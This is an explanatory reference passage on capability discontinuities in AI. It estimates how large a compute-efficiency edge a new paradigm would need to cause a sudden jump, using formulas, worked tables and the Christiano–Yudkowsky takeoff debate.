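# How large an efficiency edge a new AI method needs to cause a sudden jump in capability

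## What a capability discontinuity is and how an efficiency edge is measured

Most of the leading AI systems of the 2020s are large language models, which are neural networks that developers first train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then train further to answer questions, write software and carry out longer tasks. Nearly all of them use a network design called the Transformer. A *paradigm* is a basic method of building AI. A tuned version of the Transformer belongs to the same paradigm, while a different way of learning would begin a new one. The *incumbents* are the leading developers in the dominant paradigm, and the *frontier* is the best performance that any system has reached at a given date.

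Some researchers expect someone to find a paradigm that needs far less computing power than language models do for the same performance. AI might then jump within weeks to a level that the existing trend would have taken years to reach, or the frontier might reach next year's level a few months early and continue much as before. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that gradual progress lets people test weaker systems first and gives governments time to respond, whereas a sudden change requires every safety method to be ready before the system exists.

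In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on a blog how suddenly AI would advance. Hanson expected decades of accumulating inventions, while Yudkowsky expected the transition to superintelligence to take between hours and a few years. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued for a gradual transition in his 2018 post *Takeoff Speeds*, though Astral Codex Ten reports that he still gave a fast one about one chance in three. The dispute over new paradigms sharpened in June 2025, when Steven Byrnes argued in *Foom & Doom 1* that a method modelled on the brain would reach superintelligence suddenly and with very little computing power. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied that weaker versions of any such method would come first, and that a large paradigm shift might change the trend in AI progress but wouldn't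 necessarily.

### Training compute and the efficiency edge

Training compute is the total arithmetic that computers perform while a model learns. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps such as an addition or a multiplication. Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the figure Byrnes uses for comparison.

More compute improves performance, but how much depends on the method. A new method's *efficiency edge* is the compute the old method needs to reach a given level of performance, divided by the compute the new method needs to reach the same level. If the old method needs 100 units of compute to reach some test score and the new method needs 5, the new method has an efficiency edge of 20. Technical papers call this ratio a compute-equivalent gain, and Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, calls it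 a compute efficiency gain.

If a developer instead uses the full 100 units on the new method, the old method would need 2,000 units to match the result. Those 2,000 units are the system's *effective compute*, which is the compute its developers actually used multiplied by the efficiency of their method relative to a fixed reference method. Effective compute combines the effects of bigger computers and better methods in one measure. Because the two factors multiply, it is convenient to count in factors of ten, or *tenfolds*. An edge of 20 is 1.3 tenfolds and an edge of 1,000 is three.

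Epoch AI argues that much of what earlier work called algorithmic progress probably came from better training data, such as cleaner text, synthetic examples, and larger models' outputs used to train smaller ones. A fair estimate of a new paradigm's edge should therefore compare it with the incumbents' best current training recipe, including the data. Measuring against the Transformer as first published would give a much larger but much less informative estimate.

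An edge of 20 applies to one level of performance. The two curves may not be parallel, so the same pair of methods might show an edge of 5 in a small experiment and 50 in a large one. Such a gain is *scale-dependent*, and anyone who quotes an edge needs to give the scale. The ratio also leaves out the quantity of data. A method with high *data efficiency* reaches a given performance from few examples, but it may still use a lot of arithmetic on each one.

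A more fundamental problem is that a single scale may not suit a new paradigm. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes a forecasting model that ranks all present and future AI systems by the effective compute needed to train them, assuming that more effective compute means more intelligence. This simplification seems tolerable for successive versions of one paradigm. It works less well for a new paradigm, which may be strong where language models are weak and weak where they are strong. Its efficiency edge would then differ between tasks such as mathematics and recalling facts. In the extreme case, no amount of compute would bring the old method up to the new one's performance, and the edge would be infinite.

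Byrnes guesses that a system of the next paradigm could found and run large companies without help after training on a thousandth of the compute that developers were using for language models in 2022. He also thinks that language models will never do this at any scale, so his factor of a thousand compares the training budgets of two systems of unequal ability. At a level of performance that both methods can reach, his estimate implies an efficiency edge of at least a thousandfold.

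### Counting a jump in years

A *capability discontinuity*, or jump, is progress that arrives at once but would have taken years on the earlier trend. The idea of measuring it in years comes from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), in which a group of AI forecasting researchers studied historical technologies as a guide to what AI might do. In its worked example, the last record in a field was 600 units, set five years ago, and the record had been rising by 2 units a year. A new device now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate, and five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

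Because those five years are subtracted, a jump counts as a discontinuity only if it puts the metric ahead of its past trend. If a field stands still for a century and then makes all of the century's expected progress in one step, AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* counts no discontinuity, because the field has only returned to its trend.

AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it is worth between ten and a hundred years of progress at the past rate, and large if it is worth a hundred or more. It also labels a discontinuity "robust" if a researcher judged that the new point clearly broke with a well-formed trend, since many apparent jumps come from sparse or noisy data. Before measuring a jump, the researchers also have to judge whether the past trend looks linear or exponential, and which years to use for the average rate.

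They also leave out every case in which a metric rises from zero. When a new brand makes its first scooter, the number of scooters of that brand goes from zero to one, which works out to infinitely many years of progress but is no cause for concern. A new AI paradigm will surely be the first to do something. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* argues that if the new ability were important, some broader and older measure, such as how well people can turn resources into profit, would jump too.

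A ten-year threshold is very coarse for AI. Byrnes points out that GPT-4 came only five years after 2018, when by his reckoning language models did not exist. AI Impacts uses as an illustration a 2007 jump in computer chess worth a bit over five years of progress, which is too small to count as even a moderate discontinuity. In 2025, Greenblatt proposed a finer threshold for sudden paradigm shifts and sudden large pieces of algorithmic progress. He counted a jump as huge if it was at least as big as two years of overall AI progress, which he put at perhaps 400 times as much effective compute. He warned that the multiple might mean little if current approaches have limits that no amount of compute removes.

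In that threshold, two years of progress is the firmer part of the definition, and the factor of 400 is a rough conversion at one assumed speed. A factor of 400 in two years is a factor of 20 a year, or 1.3 orders of magnitude. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) estimated that the compute in the largest training runs was growing about 3.5-fold a year, which leaves a little under sixfold a year for better methods and data. Epoch AI's best guess for that second part is tenfold, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. Combining Epoch's figures with the 3.5 gives about 1,200 times the effective compute over two years, with a range from about 50 to about 30,000. The pace may also change from one year to the next. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted faster progress in 2026 than in 2025.

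### A jump, a bend and an earlier arrival

Suppose the incumbents multiply the effective compute of their best system by ten every year, and a new method appears at the end of year 1. The table gives the effective compute of the world's best system, in arbitrary units, without the new method and in three cases with it.

| | Start | End of year 1 | End of year 2 | End of year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
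| Old trend | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 million |
| Earlier arrival | 1,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 | 2 million |
| Bend | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1 million | 100 million |
| Jump | 1,000 | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million |

In the earlier-arrival case, the new method doubles what the best system would have had. The old trend would have produced the same doubling in about three and a half months, so every later milestone comes that much earlier and little else changes. In the jump case, the frontier moves immediately to where the trend would have put it at the end of year 3, which exactly meets Greenblatt's threshold.

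A *bend* is a change in the speed of progress without a sudden step. Here the frontier stays on its old path until the end of year 1 and then grows a hundredfold a year. If developers release a new system every month, each release brings two months' worth of the old progress, which is noticeable but not shocking. Yet by the end of year 3, the bend has brought the frontier to the same level as the jump, two years ahead of the old trend. Unlike the jump, the bend produces intermediate systems that observers can see and draw conclusions from along the way.

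Some historical trends have bent upward. AI Impacts found that the land speed record was rising by 1.8 miles per hour a year shortly before jet-propelled cars arrived and by 164 a year afterwards, with no discontinuity of more than ten years against a linear trend through all the records. Book production in western Europe had been doubling every 104 years and, soon after the printing press, was doubling every 43, though the researchers also found large jumps in that case. To tell a jump from a bend, they keep the old trend as their forecast after a single surprising point and accept that a faster trend has begun after two in a row.

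### Why the verdict depends on the metric

The old trend in the table is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal multiples. On a linear scale it curves sharply upward, because the frontier gains 9,000 units in the first year and 90,000 in the second. Someone who extrapolated linearly from the first year would count the second year's gain as ten years of progress and report a nine-year discontinuity, even though the trend had not changed.

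In real cases too, the size of a discontinuity depends on the trend it is measured against. The *Great Eastern*, an enormous civilian steamship of the nineteenth century, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend based on the Royal Navy's largest ships. Against a hyperbolic curve, on which growth itself speeds up as ships get larger, AI Impacts put the lead at 11 or 13 years. World output over ten thousand years also fits a hyperbolic curve. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* notes that this growth can be called continuous because it fits the curve, or discontinuous because the Industrial Revolution looks sudden on a scale of millennia.

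The choice of quantity matters as much as the choice of curve. Nuclear weapons represented roughly 7,000 years of progress at the previous rate in energy released per weight of explosive, but AI Impacts found no clear progress in energy per dollar, though the evidence was weak.

A few points on a benchmark can separate a useless AI from a fairly useful one. Suppose a job has a hundred steps and any error ruins it. A system that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes the job in about 0.6% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes it in about 37%, though the two score only four points apart on a test of single steps. Astral Codex Ten gives a broader version of this point in explaining Yudkowsky's position. If an AI's effective IQ triples every year, the year it goes from 5 to 15 yields a minor journal article and the year it goes from 66 to 200 transforms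 society, even though the growth rate is the same in both years.

Economic output measures what people care about, but it can lag behind capability. Christiano used it in his forecast, predicting a complete four-year period in which world output doubles before the first one-year period in which it does. Yudkowsky objected that regulators can keep a capable product off the market for years, so output might stay flat until very late even after a jump in what AI can do. Effective compute avoids this lag, but it measures what went into a system and doesn't show how much ability each further tenfold increase adds.

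### The quantities that decide the outcome

Even a large edge may not advance the frontier at first. Suppose a team's method has an edge of 20, but the team has only a hundredth of the compute used in the incumbents' largest training run (its *starting share*). It then has a fifth of their effective compute, and its system will be worse than theirs. What happens next depends on the *scale-up period*, the years the new method needs to go from its starting share to training runs as large as the incumbents'. If the method can immediately use data centres that already exist (an *overhang*), the whole edge may appear in a single release. If the scale-up takes three years, the newcomer catches up with the frontier partway through and gradually passes it, so the same edge looks more like a bend in the capability trend than a jump.

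How many years of progress an edge is worth depends on the incumbents' *growth rate*, the number of factors of ten by which their effective compute grows each year. Greenblatt's threshold implies growth of twentyfold a year. At that rate, an edge of 20 is worth one year of progress, half of what his definition of a jump requires, even if the full edge is available on full-sized training runs from the first day.

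## How an efficiency edge converts into years of progress

Three short formulas connect the edge, the starting share, the scale-up period and the incumbents' growth rate. They are an illustration made for this reference, not a published model. They are crude, but they show the direction and rough size of each quantity's effect.

### The formulas

Let *k* be the efficiency edge, *f* the newcomer's starting share, *s* the scale-up period in years, and *g* the incumbents' growth rate in factors of ten per year. Assume that *k* is the same at every scale, which may well be false, and that the algorithms on both sides improve equally fast once the new method works. Assume also that the newcomer's training runs grow relative to the incumbents' by a constant percentage each year until the two are the same size after *s* years.

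When the method first works, the newcomer has *k* × *f* times the incumbents' effective compute. If this product is less than 1, its system is worse than theirs and the frontier stays where it was. If the product is more than 1, the frontier moves at once by log₁₀(*k* × *f*) tenfolds. (The logarithm just counts tenfolds.) The incumbents take a year to add *g* tenfolds, so dividing by *g* gives the size of the jump in years:

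> Jump at first showing = log₁₀(*k* × *f*) / *g* years if *k* × *f* is more than 1, and zero otherwise

Once the scale-up is over, both sides use the same amount of compute and the starting share drops out:

> Total lead after the scale-up = log₁₀(*k*) / *g* years

In between, the newcomer's share has to rise from *f* to 1, which is log₁₀(1/*f*) tenfolds in *s* years. This comes on top of the *g* tenfolds a year that it needs merely to keep pace with the incumbents. While the newcomer leads and is still scaling up, the frontier moves at the newcomer's speed:

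> Speed of the frontier = *g* + log₁₀(1/*f*) / *s* tenfolds a year

The edge, *k*, does not appear in this last formula. A larger *k* makes the new method overtake sooner and increases the total gain, but the steepness of the climb depends on *f* and *s*. If the new method starts at a ten-thousandth of the incumbents' scale and takes ten years to catch up, the frontier moves only about a third faster than before, however large *k* is.

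### Two worked cases

Suppose the incumbents add 1.2 orders of magnitude a year, which is about sixteenfold growth, and a newcomer starts with a ten-thousandth of their compute and needs two years to match their scale. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so a ten-thousandth of that is 5 × 10²² FLOP, about 1/400 of what GPT-4 used. The table shows the newcomer's lead over the incumbents for efficiency edges of 100-fold and 100,000-fold.

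| Years since the method first worked | Newcomer's compute, as a share of the incumbents' | Lead with an edge of 100 | Lead with an edge of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/10,000 | None (100 times behind) | 0.8 years |
| 0.5 | 1/1,000 | None (10 times behind) | 1.7 years |
| 1 | 1/100 | Level | 2.5 years |
| 1.5 | 1/10 | 0.8 years | 3.3 years |
| 2 | 1 | 1.7 years | 4.2 years |
| 3 | 1 | 1.7 years | 4.2 years |

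With an efficiency edge of 100, the frontier advances at its usual speed for a year. The newcomer then overtakes the incumbents, and over the next twelve months the frontier gains 3.2 tenfolds, which would have taken the incumbents 2.7 years. After this temporary speedup, the frontier returns to its old speed, with the newcomer 1.7 years ahead.

With an edge of 100,000, the first system to appear already has ten times the incumbents' effective compute, and the frontier jumps by 0.8 years. It then climbs at the same rate as in the hundredfold case, 3.2 tenfold increases a year, but does so for two years and ends 4.2 years ahead. The thousandfold larger edge therefore adds the opening jump and a second year of fast progress. The jump is still well short of Greenblatt's two-year threshold. A newcomer this small would need an edge of about 2.5 million to reach that threshold when it first appears.

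The frontier in these examples moves 2.7 times as fast as before, and the real frontier has recently sped up similarly. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The rate for non-reasoning models is 6 points a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted two straight lines to a similar index and found that progress nearly doubled in speed from April 2024. However, on simulated data with no acceleration, their procedure still detected one 38% of the time on average. They also found that someone who extrapolated the old trend in September 2024 would have only slightly underestimated the next year's models. Index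 points aren't tenfolds of compute, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a speedup of roughly this size can happen without anything that looks like a jump.

How smooth progress looks also depends on how often the newcomer trains a new system. If it releases one every month, each release brings 2.7 months of old-trend progress. If it trains only one a year, its first system is poor, its second matches the incumbents', and its third is a hundred times ahead in effective compute. That third release is a jump of 1.7 years, although the method and budget haven't changed. The formulas assume smooth growth, so they somewhat understate how abrupt progress would be.

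The assumption of equal later progress could be wrong in either direction. A young method may have more easy improvements left. If its efficiency rose tenfold a year while the incumbents' rose threefold, it would gain a further factor of 11 over a two-year scale-up, equal to about ten months of progress at 1.2 tenfolds a year. But that gain would arrive gradually and would not enlarge the first step. A new method could also stagnate. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, use a survey of algorithms of all kinds, not only those in AI, as a guide. On very large problems, close to half of the algorithm families had barely become more efficient over several decades, while about a quarter had doubled their efficiency more than once a year.

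### How fast the incumbents are moving

The growth rate *g* combines the growth of training runs with improvements in algorithms, which in most estimates include better data. The growth of training runs is much less uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that they have grown fivefold a year since 2020, or 0.7 tenfolds a year, with a 90% interval from fourfold to sixfold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the same central figure. Redwood Research estimates 3.5-fold a year, and *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, uses about fourfold a year for the past decade.

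Published estimates of algorithmic efficiency gains range from about 3-fold to 60-fold a year. They differ partly because they are uncertain and partly because they measure different things.

The best-known figure, about threefold a year, comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They started from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a language model's error from its number of parameters and the amount of text it was trained on. They then let the effective value of each quantity grow exponentially over the years, so that a newer model could perform as if it were larger or had been trained on more text. The fit implies that the compute needed for a given error halved about every eight months. The data run from 2012 to 2023 and cover only pre-training, the first phase of training on text, so the figure is best read as a historical rate.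 *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists two later estimates that are similar: about fourfold, a guess by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei in 2025, and about threefold, from a study of the prices of open models.

These estimates are less reliable than their agreement suggests. Some of the statistical models behind such estimates assume that all developers have equally good software on any given date. Epoch AI reports researcher Parker Whitfill's argument that this assumption could make the results much too high or much too low, and that in one case true growth might be up to nine times slower than estimated.

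Ho, Denain and colleagues measured capability instead of prediction error. They placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, then compared models within three families of Meta's Llama models. Models in a family share a training recipe and differ mainly in size, so comparing them shows how much extra compute raises capability when the software stays fixed. The researchers credited software with any rise in frontier capability that extra compute could not explain. Their central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year. Two of the Llama families give estimates of fourfold and fivefold, and the third gives twentyfold, for reasons the researchers could not identify. Their full range for the yearly reduction is a factor of 1 to 50.

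We can also calculate a total for *g* from their figures without separately estimating how fast training runs have grown. The frontier rose by 0.55 units a year on their scale. Dividing that by how much capability rises with compute in each Llama family gives growth in effective compute of about 16-fold, 21-fold or 100-fold a year, and 26-fold using the average of the three. The doubts about the third family also apply to this calculation, but the 26-fold figure is close to the 30-fold growth we get by multiplying a fivefold trend in compute by a sixfold trend in software.

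The highest figures come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) takes a score that some model has already reached and measures how quickly the compute needed to reach it again falls. The median fall across score levels is 16-fold a year, and a weighted average is about 60-fold. The author's overall guess for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Each trend line is based on only a few models, and one score level gives an absurd 30,000-fold. In the discussion below the paper, a critic suspected that two models with unusually high compute use were driving the result. When the author dropped them, the median stayed at 16 and the weighted average fell to 44.

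Catching up is easier than leading because a follower knows that the target is reachable and can often train a small model on a large one's output, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of an earlier language model, BERT, with 3% of its training compute. By MIRI's measure, that is a gain of more than thirtyfold. But DistilBERT did not advance the frontier, because someone had to train BERT first. The catch-up rate indicates how long a leader can expect to stay ahead, but using it for *g* would be a mistake.

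*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four estimates into a much lower rate of about 2.5-fold a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. That figure is based mainly on the compute needed to run a model, whereas *g* refers to the compute needed to train one. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) also supports the lower end for frontier models, attributing most of their advance to compute and only a modest part to shared algorithmic progress.

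A reasonable central range for software progress at the frontier is threefold to sixfold a year, though the true figure could easily lie outside it. Multiplying that range by fivefold growth in training compute gives 15-fold to 30-fold a year, or 1.2 to 1.5 orders of magnitude. Genewein and colleagues multiply cheaper hardware, higher investment and better algorithms to get about tenfold, which they call conservative. Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold for software alone would bring the total to 50-fold.

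### The edge that a jump requires

Reversing the formula gives the edge needed for a jump of a given size. If the newcomer uses as much compute as the incumbents from the start, its edge has to equal the total gain the incumbents would have made over the years skipped. At 15-fold a year, a two-year jump requires a 225-fold edge (15 × 15).

| Incumbents' growth in effective compute | Basis for the rate | Edge for a two-year jump | Edge for a ten-year jump |
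|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold a year | Genewein and colleagues' conservative figure | 100 | 10¹⁰ |
| 15-fold a year | Compute fivefold, software threefold | 225 | about 6 × 10¹¹ |
| 30-fold a year | Compute fivefold, software sixfold | 900 | about 6 × 10¹⁴ |
| 50-fold a year | Compute fivefold, software tenfold | 2,500 | about 10¹⁷ |

The ten-year column corresponds to the lower limit of what AI Impacts counts as a moderate discontinuity. Because the field moves so fast, the required edge is implausibly large. An edge of 6 × 10¹¹ would let someone match the Grok 4 training run with fewer than 10¹⁵ operations, which one high-end AI chip can perform in about a second. A ten-year jump is therefore not a serious prospect unless the old method could never reach the new one's level, in which case the edge has no finite value.

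A two-year jump is a more useful test. It would be like going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 in a single release. On the scale that Ho and colleagues built, two years of frontier progress is 1.1 units, and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 1.05 units above the original GPT-4 (March 2023).

All these figures assume equal compute. A newcomer with less compute needs a proportionally larger edge to make up the difference. At 15-fold annual growth, an immediate two-year jump requires an edge of 2,250 for a newcomer with a tenth of the incumbents' compute, 22,500 for one with a hundredth, and 2.25 million for one with a ten-thousandth. Byrnes's claim implies an edge of at least a thousand. At equal compute, an edge of exactly a thousand equals 2.6 years of progress at 15-fold annual growth and 2.0 years at 30-fold. For a two-year jump to appear immediately with that edge, the newcomer's first run would have to be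 almost a quarter the size of the incumbents' at 15-fold growth and nine-tenths of their size at 30-fold. A small team that discovers the method on a modest budget is unlikely to manage a run that large, but a large developer that adopts the method could.

When existing methods improve faster, a new method needs a larger efficiency edge to jump the same number of years ahead, because each year of the old trend contains more progress. If annual growth, *g*, doubles from 15-fold to 30-fold, the edge needed for a two-year jump becomes 4 times larger, and the edge for a ten-year jump about a thousand times larger. A given edge still produces an equally capable system, but the old trend would have reached that level sooner. A high *g* is therefore no reassurance to someone who worries about how far ability rises overnight rather than how many years that saves.

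Uncertainty about *g* makes the required edge very uncertain too. Ho and colleagues' estimates of software improvement range from 1-fold to 50-fold a year, which puts the edge needed for a two-year jump at equal compute anywhere between 25 and 62,500. While that range is so wide, even knowing that a new method has an edge of 500 wouldn't settle whether it would cause a jump.

*g* is also unlikely to stay constant. Epoch AI notes that capabilities recently improved over a year in which training compute grew little. It also finds that the combined power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year, half the rate at which training runs have grown. Training compute can outgrow total compute only by taking a larger share of it, and Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* points out that this cannot continue indefinitely. If training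 compute slowed to 2.5-fold growth and software kept improving threefold, an edge of 100 would be worth 2.3 years at equal compute instead of 1.7, which would be enough to count as a jump.

Automated AI research would instead make a given edge worth less time. Eth and Davidson argue that AI systems able to do all the work of AI research could accelerate software progress even without new hardware. Tadepalli finds a self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of simulation runs but warns against reading this as a probability. If the incumbents' growth rate merely doubled, from 1.2 to 2.4 factors of ten a year, a 100-fold edge would be worth ten months of progress instead of twenty. A new paradigm that arrived during such an acceleration would have to be far better than existing methods to stand out.

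### How a jump could happen although methods improve in steps

Christiano argued for a gradual transition partly on the grounds that a slightly worse version of something is easier to work out than the thing itself, so someone will usually build the worse version first. If each improvement then reaches the frontier as soon as someone finds it, the frontier moves in small steps. With the incumbents growing 15-fold a year, a doubling of efficiency at full scale is worth three months of progress, and a fivefold improvement is worth seven. A two-year jump therefore requires either one very large step, with no useful intermediate version, or intermediate versions that don't reach the frontier, because they are kept secret or because the method is neglected until its edge is already large.

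Some single ideas have brought very large gains. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis of post-training techniques, which improve a model after its main training through prompting, further tuning or added software tools. Individual techniques often gave more than a fivefold gain in a particular domain and occasionally gave about a hundredfold. Epoch AI's list includes a roughly tenfold gain from the first reasoning models on science and mathematics tests. At full scale, a hundredfold gain equals 1.7 years of progress if the incumbents grow 15-fold a year and 1.4 years if they grow 30-fold.

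The largest known steps of this kind come close to the two-year threshold without reaching it, and only in the domains that suit them. Across many benchmarks combined, reasoning models produced a bend in the trend rather than a jump. All of these techniques were additions to existing language models, so we can't use them to set an upper limit on the gain from a different way of learning, which might be larger. Still, a general thousandfold gain in one step would be well outside what developers have experienced since language models became dominant.

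A developer could also make many ordinary improvements in private and reveal only the combined result. In the worked case with an edge of 100, a newcomer that released nothing until the end of its scale-up would surprise everyone else with 1.7 years of progress at once. Its own staff would have seen only a bend in the trend, but the outsiders who saw a jump would include the governments and rival developers that would have to react.

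The observed gaps between developers are much shorter than two years. Ho and colleagues found the ten most capable models within about 0.2 units of each other, or less than five months of progress at the frontier's pace. The Chinese company DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, within months and with less training compute. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that in October 2026 the best open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, was 6 to 7 months behind the closed frontier on cybersecurity tasks. However, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* finds that a meaningful part of developers' efficiency gains is proprietary, and concludes that techniques may spread more slowly than people often assume.

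But these gaps show how quickly rivals follow a product they can see. A released model shows them that something is possible, and its outputs help them imitate it. A secret method gives them neither advantage, so a lead based on one could last longer than these gaps suggest. Keeping the secret during the scale-up would be hard. In the worked case, the newcomer has to expand its training runs ten-thousandfold relative to the incumbents' without any funder, chip supplier or departing employee revealing the idea. A large developer that already owns the computers and doesn't usually publish its research could do this much more easily than a start-up.

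A method may be public but neglected. Suppose it is 1,000 times as efficient as the incumbent method, but only a small group works on it, using a ten-thousandth of the compute that goes into the best language models. The group's systems then have a tenth of the effective compute of those models, and anyone who compares the finished products will conclude that the method is inferior.

Comparing the two at equal compute would correct this mistake at once, and it would take little compute, since a developer would only have to train a small language model beside the small system. For neglect to last, something has to keep people from making the comparison or make its result misleading. There are precedents for a misleading result. Epoch AI suggests that reasoning training, and training on human ratings of a model's answers, would probably have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2,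 yet became very important for models the size of GPT-4 and GPT-5. Small experiments also often mislead in the other direction. Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has described many ideas that look good in small experiments and fail in large ones. Developers therefore have good reason to discount promising small results, even though a few of those results would hold up at scale.

Epoch AI's writer, however, doubts that many very large improvements are left to find, because researchers would probably have found them already. This objection is strongest for variations on the Transformer, which every leading developer has strong reasons to explore. It is weaker for methods unlike the Transformer, because far fewer people are in a position to notice when one starts to work.

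Of the three routes, neglect requires the least, because it doesn't depend on a single enormous insight or a well-kept secret, and an incumbent can complete it. An incumbent that finally takes the method seriously already owns the data centres, so the starting share is close to 1 and the scale-up may be short. If the incumbents' effective compute is growing by 1.2 factors of ten a year, an edge of 1,000 would then be worth 2.5 years. A cautious developer would probably try smaller runs first. If it released systems built at a thousandth, a hundredth and a tenth of full scale before the full-sized one, the first would be about level with the existing frontier, and each later system would add about ten months of progress.

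## The case that a better method joins the existing trend

A cautious developer that first tries a new method on small training runs turns one large gain into several smaller ones. Christiano argued in 2018 that technologies usually arrive gradually even when nobody plans it. Inventors find a poor version before a good one, and competitors adopt the new technology as soon as it is slightly better than what they have. If AI follows this pattern, a new paradigm could eventually have an enormous efficiency edge without causing a jump, because the most capable systems would gain that edge a little at a time.

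### Why the moment of adoption matters more than the final edge

Christiano argues that a slightly worse version would come first and would itself be very valuable. An AI a little short of extraordinary intelligence would bring almost as much economic growth and military power, so its builders would use it and their rivals would try to match it. The extraordinary system would then arrive in a world that had already changed a lot.

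Christiano accepted a reader's restatement of the idea in terms of trade-offs. Developers want AI to be as useful as possible, but they have to trade some qualities against others, such as generality against speed. The range of combinations they can achieve tends to widen gradually. A new method may do far better on one quality, but at first it usually does worse on the others.

The size of the jump from a better method depends heavily on how soon developers adopt it. Suppose a new method starts out a hundred times less efficient than existing methods and improves tenfold a year relative to them. It catches up after two years. If every developer switches that day, frontier progress speeds up from 1.2 to 2.2 orders of magnitude a year, without a sudden jump. If they wait six months, the new method is about three times as efficient, and switching causes a jump equal to five months of progress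 at the earlier rate. For a two-year jump, developers would have to ignore the better method for 2.4 years after it caught up, until it was about 250 times as efficient.

Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, describes a similar pattern across many technologies, in which the first version almost always has very low practical value and improvement is very quick after that. He warns that he hasn't rigorously checked how widely the pattern holds. If it does hold, we should expect a new paradigm to steepen the trend, since a method has to improve faster than another to overtake it.

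Critics of the gradual view reply that a weak method attracts little money and few researchers, so many easy improvements remain when everyone switches to it. This is a good reason to expect a sharper bend in the trend. If the extra effort made the method in the example improve a hundredfold a year relative to the old one, the frontier would advance by 3.2 orders of magnitude a year, the same speed as in the earlier worked cases. Developers would still pass through every intermediate level, though.

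The gradual view also allows for exceptions. Some technologies require such a large fixed outlay that nobody can build a cheap, poor version first. Others improve abruptly because someone finds an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly with problem size, which gives it a huge advantage on large problems from the start. When a reader raised this second possibility, Christiano said he knew of no such case with much economic importance, and that he would probably change his view a lot if such cases were common.

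### Yudkowsky's replies

Yudkowsky answered *Takeoff Speeds* point by point in a 2021 debate with Christiano that Astral Codex Ten describes as scattered over several blog posts and chat logs. He accepted that weaker precursors of any powerful AI will exist, but denied that they will be strong enough, or around for long enough, to make any difference. Physicists in Chicago had a nuclear reactor that could almost sustain a chain reaction only an hour before they had the first one that could. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first powered aeroplane, but these were not versions of it that flew 80% slower.

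His main objection is that having most of the parts of a technology does not give you most of its performance. An AI with nineteen of the twenty necessary insights may be far less than 95% as capable as one with all twenty. He cites AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go. Most of its techniques were familiar, yet it broke the trend in how well computers played. He also questions whether any online retailer had 95% of Amazon's ideas and a tenth of its value.

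Yudkowsky also disputes Christiano's second premise, arguing that a slightly worse AI may be worth much less than a slightly better one if something other than intelligence limits its use. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day does little good when trials and approval take up most of the time. Developers of a promising but limited system might therefore have little reason to deploy it, and rivals would have little to copy. The objection is weaker for language models, which companies can sell and improve without anyone's approval. It would apply better to a method whose early versions did only what language models could already do.

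Christiano and Yudkowsky argued longest over chimpanzees and humans. Human brains are close to chimpanzee brains in design, but chimpanzees have less than a tenth of our effect on the world. Christiano argues that evolution was selecting for survival and reproduction, so our effect on the world was a side effect, and side effects can change abruptly. AI developers work directly on usefulness, so he expects it to rise more steadily. Yudkowsky answers that it doesn't matter what evolution was selecting for. A small change to an ape's brain produced an animal that could eventually build nuclear power stations, so small changes with very wide effects must be possible. He adds that a difference between evolution and engineering is no evidence that engineering will progress smoothly.

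Yudkowsky is right that the human case shows such a step is possible. It is much weaker evidence on whether thousands of well-funded researchers would fail to take the step until its effect was enormous. It is also a poor guide to speed, because people with the same brains made stone tools for a very long time while they accumulated the knowledge needed to build power stations.

AlphaGo is a better precedent because people were trying to make computers play Go. But few organisations were spending much money on the problem before DeepMind did, so AlphaGo is weak evidence about a field in which several of the world's richest companies compete. Supporters of the gradual view generally expect surprises in areas that few people are working on, but steady progress in a field this competitive.

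A critic pointed out that the distinction between crowded and uncrowded fields depends on where one draws a field's boundary. Few people were working on heavier-than-air flight when the Wright brothers took it up, but more were working on flight as a whole, including balloons and airships. After a sudden jump in AI, a defender of the gradual view could always say that the winning method came from an uncrowded field. To avoid this, we have to fix the boundary in advance. For a new paradigm, the relevant group is the capable people working on methods other than language models, who are far fewer than the people working on AI as a whole.

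### Why a new paradigm may need a large cluster first

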